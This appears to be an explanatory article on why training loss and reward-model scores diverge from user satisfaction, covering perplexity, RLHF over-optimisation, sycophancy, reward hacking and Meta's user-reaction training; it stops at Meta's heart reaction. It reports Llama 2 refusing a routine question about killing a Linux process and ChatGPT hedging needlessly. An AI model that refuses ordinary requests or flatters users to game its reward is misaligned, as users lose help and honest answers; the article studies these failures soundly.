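# Training Loss and User Satisfaction in Deployed Language Models: How They Diverge and How to Measure It

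## Training loss, user satisfaction and the steps between them

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and programmers' coding assistants all run on such models. Engineers shape a model's behaviour by choosing a number that a computer can calculate, rather than by writing the behaviour by hand. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal settings, called parameters, step by step to improve that number. The number is called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better.

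People who use the finished product want things like a correct answer or code that runs. No formula exists for these, so developers train on a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what users value. The two usually improve together, which is why chat products are useful, but the proxy can also improve while users get less of what they value. How that happens depends on the stage of training, because each stage uses a different proxy or different data.

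### Pre-training: predicting the next token

Pre-training comes first and has usually taken most of the computing. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025, pre-training the underlying model took 2.8 million hours of processor time and the reinforcement learning that followed took 147,000 hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Lambert adds that the later stages have grown quickly since.

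The computer works through an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position the model gives its probabilities for the next token, the computer looks up which token in fact came next, and the procedure changes the parameters a little so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, the *next-token loss* is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

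The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token given probability 1 has a loss of 0 nats, a token given 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a token given 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

Researchers often report the exponential of this loss, the *perplexity*, because it is easy to interpret. A perplexity of k means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) gives the example of a loss of 2 nats, which is a perplexity of about 7.4. Low perplexity indicates that a model is confident, but *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a model can still produce factually wrong text.

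Pre-training produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Lambert gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant breeders' rights. This is a reasonable guess at what a web page might contain.

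The loss on a token depends on the probability the model gave it, not on how much a mistake there would matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists this as one reason likelihood is a poor guide to quality, because the objective does not distinguish an important error, such as making up a fact, from an unimportant one, such as picking the wrong synonym.

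In a hypothetical case, a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and a doctor's reference answer is 200 tokens long. The current model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the token with the correct dose and 0.50 to each of the other 199 tokens. A new version assigns only 0.1 to the correct dose and nearly all the remaining probability to a wrong number. It also matches the doctor's style more closely, which raises the probability of each of the other tokens from 0.50 to 0.52.

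The change at the dose adds ln(0.9/0.1)/200, or about 0.011 nats, to the mean loss. The change in style subtracts ln(0.52/0.50) for each style token, which lowers the mean loss by about 0.039 nats. Overall, the loss falls by 0.028 nats and the perplexity drops from 1.99 to 1.94, even though the version with the lower loss will usually give the wrong dose. The same improvement on fewer than sixty style tokens would be enough to offset the error.

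The dose token has by far the highest loss in the new version's answer, and further training on the same text would tend to correct the error. The example therefore doesn't show that pre-training teaches models to get doses wrong. Average loss is misleading when someone uses it to choose between two imperfect models or to decide that one of them is finished.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a stronger result about dilution by averaging, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model of the standard type copies some string correctly and with near certainty however long the string gets, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them is arbitrarily close to zero. They tested this with a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end, on a small model trained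 for copying and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed and the difference in log-perplexity between the two strings shrank towards zero. The Gemma results were noisy, and copying bits is very different from giving medical advice, but a wrong dose is diluted in the same way, because one wrong token is averaged with very many right ones.

Besides averaging, a model's confidence can make loss diverge from accuracy. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, always with the same confidence c, and gets a share a of them right. Its loss is −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c). A model that is right 85 per cent of the time at 90 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.43. One that is right 90 per cent of the time at 99 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.47. The more accurate model has the higher loss because its confidence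 has grown more than its accuracy. A developer who selects by perplexity would reject it. Whether that choice would make users less satisfied depends on how the product uses the model's confidence.

### Imitating example answers

Everything after pre-training is called *post-training*, and it usually starts with imitation. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to predict those answers. People wrote the answers in the early days, but they now come largely from other models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to make InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Their reason was that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

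This stage trains the model on different text. As Lambert explains, the loss is still next-token loss, but it counts only the tokens of the answer. The trained model answers a question instead of adding more like it, which is a large gain for users. But the problem in the dose example remains, and imitation has another weakness, which is that nothing in the loss marks one answer as better than another. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the objective pushes a model to give probability to all the human examples, including the poor ones.

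### Learning a reward from comparisons

To tell a model that one answer is better than another, developers need a number for "better". They get it by showing people two or more answers to the same prompt and asking which is best, then training a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choice. The usual form is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and sets

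$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, there is an even chance that a rater prefers A. If A leads by one point, the probability is 73 per cent, and if it leads by three points, 95 per cent. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. A high score therefore means that a response is better than the alternatives, not that it is good enough. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. Pre-training uses the same idea, with the next token in place of the rater's choice.

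*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models typically reach at most 60 to 75 per cent accuracy when predicting human preferences on comparisons outside their training data. Part of the shortfall arises because people disagree about which response is better. Even the researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another on only 73 per cent of comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the procedure shifts the parameters so that answers with high scores become more likely. The whole arrangement is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and its objective is

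$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and π_ref is the model before this stage. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. It is the log of an answer's probability under the new model minus the log of its probability under the old one, averaged over answers that the new model writes. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3 nats. The constant β sets the penalty per nat.

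Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the model's outputs similar to the text that people judged to train the reward model. A score for very different text is an extrapolation and may be worthless.

Newer training recipes also use rewards from programs that check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. Developers use these results directly, without a model of anyone's preferences. According to Lambert's account of the recipes of 2026, several developers, including Nvidia and DeepSeek, now train a number of specialist models this way and merge their skills into one model. A passed test is stronger evidence than a prediction of what a rater would prefer, but it is still a proxy, because code can pass every test and be unreadable to the person who has to maintain it.

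### Four things that get run together

Once a product is released, "Did it work?" can mean four different things, and the example of the parent with the sick child is enough to tell them apart.

The *training signal* is the number the developer optimised, such as the next-token loss on the doctor's answer or the score from a reward model. *Satisfaction in the moment* is the parent's assessment on reading the reply, which is clear and kind, so the parent clicks the thumbs-up. *Satisfaction later* is the same parent's assessment after learning more. If a pharmacist notices the next morning that the dose is wrong, the parent would now give the same reply the lowest mark. The *outcome* is what happened to the child, and it needs to be measured independently of the parent's approval.

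Users' later satisfaction is usually better informed than their first reaction, but it can't replace measuring the outcome. A parent may stay satisfied for years with an answer that did harm because they never spoke to a pharmacist, or may be furious even though their child is well.

A thumbs-up is especially confusing because it records satisfaction in the moment and, once a company trains on it, also serves as the training signal. From then on, a rising share of thumbs-up is weak evidence that users are happier, because the model was trained to raise that share. Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, is the best-known result of this training.

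### How the gap opens

A proxy can cause trouble by leaving something out. The next-token loss leaves out consequences. A Bradley-Terry score does so more subtly, because it reflects how reliably raters choose one answer over the other but not how much the choice matters. If 19 in 20 raters prefer the reply with the friendlier opening, its fitted lead is ln 19, or about 2.9 points. The lead is the same if 19 in 20 prefer the reply with the correct dose, so a reward model that fits these choices gives the two advantages equal weight.

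The raters may also not represent the users. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and said that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier, milder case in which raters and researchers disagreed about what makes a good summary, and the model produced summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. Lambert and Calandra complain more generally that reward models learn from a closed set of comparisons that does not match the end users. For example, a contractor judging an answer to someone else's medical question has no sick child to treat, and therefore no reason to check the number in the answer.

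In the standard form of RLHF, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no effect on which prompt comes next. The reward is given when the answer ends, so it cannot account for anything that happens afterwards, including the pharmacist's involvement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used the term "inadequate human feedback" for the general problem that some behaviour has consequences that are too hard or too slow for people to evaluate when they give the reward. It had much more capable future systems in mind, but a lay rater with a question about dosage already faces this problem.

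Training optimizes the proxy as hard as it can. All three faults would be tolerable if it optimized less strongly. This problem is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in the wording Lambert quotes, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

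*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a model that has three possible answers to a prompt. The model gives each of the first two answers 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward gives 60 per cent weight to true acceptability and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature. Suppose, for illustration, that the feature scores 0 for the two common answers and 1 for the rare one. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

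In the starting model's output this reward looks respectable. It ranks the two common answers correctly and correlates with true acceptability, and the answer it overrates hardly ever turns up. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which is to multiply each answer's starting probability by e to the power r/β and rescale so that the probabilities add to one. Lowering β makes the charge for moving cheaper, and so increases the pressure on the reward:

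| Setting | Share of the rare, worst answer | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A little optimisation pressure raises both the reward and the quality, because most of the early movement is from the second answer to the first. With more pressure, the reward keeps rising but quality falls to well below where it started. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward. In the table, that regime has begun by the third row. The developer sees the reward column but has to estimate the values in the last column.

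The harm from over-optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error. Selecting for ever higher proxy values eventually becomes useless if extreme errors are somewhat more common than extreme quality, and harmful if they are much more common, because the highest scores then belong mostly to large errors. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, and which a fresh sample of the same test will expose. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the model really has improved at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old, but the proxy was never quite right. Testing new prompts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal the problem. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for human judgements not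 used in training, adversarial prompts and safety tests before trusting a high reward. Experiments on real models have found the same rise and fall as the table.

### A request for measurements in 2021

Researchers knew much of this in theory before chat products had a mass public, but they had measured much less of it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals, each for up to a million dollars over two years, for research on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the part on measuring risks. He defined a measurement as a reproducible quantity, which excludes thought experiments and single anecdotes, however striking. Subjective judgements can qualify if the researcher employs human raters to turn them into data.

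He wanted researchers to measure *objective hacking*, in which a model finds outputs that score well on the explicit reward but that nobody intended or wanted. Later writers mostly call this *reward hacking*. He suggested comparing weak and strong supervisors. Researchers would train a model on the approval of hurried crowd workers, then have a more careful person examine the same outputs to see how much hacking the crowd workers had missed. They would then repeat this with larger models. The problem is manageable if a slightly more attentive supervisor can prevent hacking by a much stronger model, but not if the care required grows faster than the model does.

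Steinhardt also asked for measurements of the gap between what a model can do and what it does for the person using it. His example was a coding assistant that writes a correct function when the surrounding code is professional, and a buggy one when the surrounding code looks like a beginner's. Next-token loss doesn't penalize this behavior, since bugs presumably do tend to follow a beginner's code in the training text. He counted a model's improvement as evidence of such a gap if it came from adding an irrelevant phrase to the prompt, because the model must already have had the ability, but not if it came from extra training on a particular task, which may have supplied the missing ability.

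Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists a total of $14,459,002, which also covered the request's other research directions, such as interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings).

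## GPT-3, InstructGPT and the summarisation experiments

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next token of web pages. OpenAI demonstrated the model with a surprisingly fluent news story it had generated about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The fluency depended partly on *decoding*, the procedure that turns a trained model's probabilities into text. Decoding picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities. If a low next-token loss were the same thing as good writing, the best decoding procedure would be to search for the most probable text.

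### Probable text and good text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that searching for the most probable text can produce repetition. The usual search method is beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. Given the opening of the unicorn story, beam search with 32 candidates repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over.

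The table gives their results for the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The perplexity is GPT-2's own on each kind of text, and a passage counts as a loop if it ends by repeating a phrase at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
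| Random draws from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search found text to which GPT-2 assigned far higher probability than it did to human writing, but the text was useless. It fell into loops because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the problem comes from the nature of language, since people avoid stating the obvious and their writing therefore keeps moving away from the most predictable word. For this reason, they doubted that larger models with the same training objective would fix it.

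Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities fails differently, because the tiny probabilities of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens add up. If those tokens together have 1 per cent of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one, and the model then has to continue from the mistake. Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling* as a remedy, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. The set is small when a few tokens have most of the probability and large when the probability is spread over many.

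Cutting off unlikely tokens became standard practice. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) called such methods ubiquitous and, to explain why they work, offered a proof that a suitable cut-off can guarantee that every sampled token could really occur at that point. Researchers are still trying to improve decoding, as in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026).

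In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowd workers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely different probabilities on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with likelihood until the log-probability of the whole continuation reached about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this the *likelihood trap*. If those continuations were 30 tokens long, like the others in the study, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

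One prompt was the start of an article about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 read like ordinary sports reporting. A more probable one, at −14, finished the sentence and then repeated the prompt. For a different prompt, a continuation at −229 was gibberish.

The exact turning point is unreliable because it comes from 100 texts, and agreement between raters in Zhang and colleagues' wider study was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the rise and fall is consistent with Holtzman's results and with what translation researchers had already noticed, that searching harder for probable output eventually makes translations worse.

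Zhang and colleagues traced the poor quality of purely random samples to the training objective. Next-token loss penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote. It does much less to penalise high probability on bad text, so good sequences tend to be likely, but some bad ones are too.

They also tried to exploit the rising part of the curve with *selective sampling*, which favoured probable texts but discarded everything beyond the turning point. Raters liked it less than every other method in the comparison. One suspected reason was that the turning point varies from prompt to prompt, so a single cut-off discarded almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half the samples for others.

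Some researchers nevertheless used perplexity to grade generated text. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this practice in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, using 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve more times, GPT-2's average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. In a slightly different set of passages, deleting just the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

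Those averages exaggerate the effect, because a few very short passages with enormous perplexities dominate them. Repeating the last token once lowered the average to 235 but raised perplexity in 70 per cent of the passages. Adding three extra copies of the last ten tokens, however, lowered the perplexity of every passage. Wang and colleagues collected no human ratings, but the copies clearly did not improve the articles. Perplexity fell because of the same averaging that hid the wrong dose in the medical example.

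### Meena, where lower perplexity meant better conversation

In January 2020, a team at Google reported a result that appears to show the opposite. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot trained only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of social media conversation.

Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. A bot's score was the average of the percentages of its replies that met each criterion. The second criterion was included to catch bots that relied on generic replies. A dummy bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 per cent of the time but was never specific.

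Adiwardana and colleagues then trained many versions of Meena with different numbers of layers, training lengths and other settings, and compared each version's perplexity on unseen conversations with its score from human raters. Perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in scores when workers chatted freely with the bots, and 94 per cent on a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72 per cent. Adding a filter and tuning the decoding better raised its score to 79 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for people.

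Both results can hold because they concern different perplexities. Adiwardana and colleagues compared models that used the same decoding procedure, and measured how well each one predicted conversations written by people. Zhang and colleagues took a single model and compared texts it had written, according to the probability it gave them. A model gets a better perplexity on human conversations by learning more about how people talk, whereas a model-written text can get a better perplexity just by being more predictable.

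The Meena study shows both effects. When Adiwardana and colleagues used beam search to generate Meena's answers to why it liked the ocean, the top replies were variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." For their ratings, they instead sampled 20 replies at random and kept the most probable one. In Zhang's GPT-2 experiment, fewer than one sample in 200 lay beyond the turning point. At that rate, a set of 20 would include such a sample less than a tenth of the time, whereas beam search selects for them.

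Perplexity on human text is therefore a reasonable way to choose between models of the same kind, trained on similar data for the same job. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that better perplexity might make a human-level score achievable, though they said it was unclear whether the trend would continue. Their score also covered only whether a reply was sensible and specific, and a user who wanted help would need more than that.

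### Summaries and human preferences

OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Companies could build products on it, but it was still a base model that continued text. In September of that year, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published summarisation experiments that tested whether a model would do better if it learned from people's choices between summaries.

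The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Many Reddit users add a short summary to their posts, which provided more than 100,000 human examples to imitate. Researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases shared with a human summary. ROUGE correlates poorly with people's opinions, so Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons and used them to train a summariser by RLHF.

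People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human examples. Human judges also found that optimising the reward model gave better summaries than optimising ROUGE. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which judges may prefer because they cover more of the post. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the users' own about 65 per cent of the time, some five points less than before the correction.

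This experiment also shows that the likelihood trap does not apply to every task. Stiennon and colleagues always picked the most probable token, because this worked better than nucleus sampling for short summaries. Holtzman and colleagues had expected repetition and blandness to be less of a problem when the input largely determines the output, as in translation or summarising, than in open-ended writing.

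### InstructGPT

In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to nearly everything OpenAI's customers asked GPT-3 to do. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the tuned models on OpenAI's website. Nearly half the prompts were requests for a piece of writing. The next most common were open questions (12 per cent) and brainstorming (11 per cent).

The contractors who supplied the human judgements had passed a screening test. They ranked several answers to each prompt, and the reward model was trained on the rankings for about 33,000 prompts. For the final evaluation, contractors judged answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

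Human labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A tuned model of the same size as GPT-3 won 85 per cent of comparisons, and 71 per cent when Ouyang and colleagues put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 85 per cent win rate is a lead of 1.73 points and 71 per cent is a lead of 0.90. The worked examples thus closed almost half of the gap without any change to GPT-3's parameters. So a good part of the benefit of tuning was that customers no longer had to draw out abilities the model already had. Next-token loss on web pages would not have revealed this benefit. The larger GPT-3 would surely have predicted those pages better than a model less than a hundredth its size, but raters still preferred the smaller model's output. Meena's relationship between perplexity and ratings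 held among models trained for the same objective, whereas these two were trained for different ones.

The contractors' preference for InstructGPT reflected more than style. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It did no better on two tests of social bias, and it could still accept a false premise or give a long, hedging answer to a simple question.

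InstructGPT also scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an *alignment tax*. They reversed much of it by mixing ordinary next-token training on the original data into the reinforcement learning, and the contractors liked the resulting model as much as the one trained without this change.

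A developer who had looked only at those four benchmarks might have rejected InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found further evidence that public benchmarks were a poor guide. They trained GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared each result with a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' example answers. Contractors preferred the FLAN model to this baseline 30 per cent of the time, the T0 model 27 per cent and InstructGPT 73 per cent. The academic collections leaned towards tasks with answers that are easy to mark, while customers mostly wanted writing.

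The strongest reason to doubt these win rates is that the contractors who judged the models came from the group whose preferences were used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked contractors who had supplied no training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned only the quirks of a few individuals. But the second group were also paid to rate answers to other people's prompts. The customers who wrote those prompts, and knew what they needed the answers for, did not rate the answers.

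Developers have since changed most parts of this process. They can now use model-written examples, automatic checks and *direct preference optimisation*, a 2023 method that trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. For evaluation, many developers use an LLM judge (a language model that compares the answers) instead of the contractors.

### Too much of a good reward

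Stiennon and colleagues had already found the method's weakness in 2020. They trained summarisers with increasing amounts of optimisation against one fixed reward model and had people judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, people's ratings fell below the prediction and then declined while the predicted quality kept rising, so that eventually higher reward model scores corresponded to worse summaries.

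Charting this curve properly takes a great many human judgements, because each model needs separate judgements at every level of optimisation pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model, which labelled the comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold-standard model.

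They did the optimising in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is the output. The pressure on the proxy grows with n. In both cases the curves took a simple form if d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

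R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation eats into the improvement. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which uses the same letter.)

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2. These values are invented, but they make the shape of the best-of-n curve easy to follow. The gain is then d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. For best-of-n the KL divergence is conventionally log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d also corresponds to a number of answers per prompt:

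| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers per prompt | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Sampling six answers gives nearly two-thirds of the maximum gain, and going from 150 answers to 1,400 adds very little. With these coefficients, best-of-n sampling would not ruin a product in practice, because the computing would become too expensive long before d = 5. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since it changes the model itself and can keep changing it for as long as training lasts.

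The logarithm in the second formula makes the decline more gradual. The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), which would be about 55 for the same two coefficients. Each method has its own fitted coefficients, so this figure is not evidence that reinforcement learning is better. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to lose it, so a KL limit that suits one method is wrong for the other.

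Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, roughly in line with its logarithm, which made it possible to predict the gold score that a larger proxy would reach. Larger language models started from a better position and gained less from optimisation. However, the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for them, and quality peaked at about the same distance, so using a more capable model did not protect against a flawed reward.

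The "true" quality in all these curves was a score from the gold model. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one reward model imperfectly imitates another, but not how far the gold model's scores were from people's actual opinions. Human raters also tire, disagree and change their minds, which a fixed model does not. The evidence from people comes from the earlier summarisation test, which found the same rise and fall on one narrow task. Neither experiment establishes the distance at which the users of a particular chat product would start to be worse off.

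### Objective mismatch

In 2023, Lambert and Calandra named the general problem *objective mismatch*, a term they borrowed from robotics and control. In those fields, a system may first learn to predict its surroundings and then use the predictions to act. The predictor that is most accurate overall does not always lead to the best actions, because it may be inaccurate in the situations that matter for the task.

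Lambert and Calandra divided RLHF into three parts, each with its own measure of success. The reward model should predict raters' choices, the language model should earn a high reward, and the finished product should do well in evaluations. Developers tend to assume that progress on one carries over to the others, but the mathematics does not guarantee this. A reward model that is easy to optimise may be a bad guide to quality, and a training run in which the reward climbs steadily may be producing a worse model. Lambert and Calandra thought that people in the field commonly assumed a model was improving as long as its reward was rising.

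Their examples came from products. Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a computer program, apparently because its training had rewarded caution around words like "kill". ChatGPT hedged needlessly, gave long-winded answers and, in one version, showed what OpenAI acknowledged as "laziness". In each case, they argued, the reward model scored a kind of phrase too highly even though it didn't help the user, and reinforcement learning then produced more of it.

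Next-token prediction has a mismatch too, since nearly all evaluations score whole answers rather than single tokens. Lambert and Calandra considered it less misleading, because developers treat the reward as a direct measure of how good the product is but don't usually treat the pre-training loss that way.

The paper makes an argument without running an experiment, and its examples don't prove the diagnosis. A refusal like Llama 2's could come from a faulty reward model or from safety instructions that raters followed faithfully, and these would need different fixes. The paper's useful advice, which follows from separating the links, is to hold the evaluation fixed while changing the reward model, and to plot the evaluation against the reward during training to see where they diverge. According to the paper, direct preference optimisation removes the gap between reward model and language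 model by merging the two. It doesn't settle whose preferences to use or how to judge the model's output, and it can still over-optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that a 2024 study led by Rafailov, who had also led the work on direct preference optimisation, found the same rise and fall in methods of this type.

That paper, from September 2026, also tests the link between reward model and language model by asking how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data without finding a clean rule for it. The new answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

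$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning treats the qualities of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve. The best of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so finding an answer much better than the best so far takes enormously more draws. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, which caps what the data can contribute. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If K is the larger, the extra freedom to move away from the original model buys nothing and risks over-optimisation.

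In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then used to select the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns to data diminish very quickly. Growth proportional to M explained only 57 per cent. Ignoring constants, the square-root rule implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. Doubling the data allows about 0.7 nats more divergence.

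The pattern held when the experiment added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. But random noise averages out with more data, unlike a preference that all the raters share, perhaps for longer or more flattering answers. A model again provided the gold score, and the paper leaves human preferences to future work.

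## Meta's chat products trained on user reactions

Once a chat product has millions of users, the developer can collect judgements from the people who wrote the prompts, which InstructGPT's evaluation lacked. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for training on such judgements at Meta. They shared the worry that hired raters may not represent users. Users also react to far more answers than a company could pay raters to judge.

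In March 2026, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, described fifteen versions of a model for chatting with AI characters. The team tried several kinds of user reaction as training signals but kept hired annotators as the main source of reward, because the signals from live users were too noisy and too easy to exploit.

### Choosing the heart

Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can press and hold a response to attach an emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and connected with long-term satisfaction. They chose the Love reaction, a heart, which users give to about one response in 1,000.

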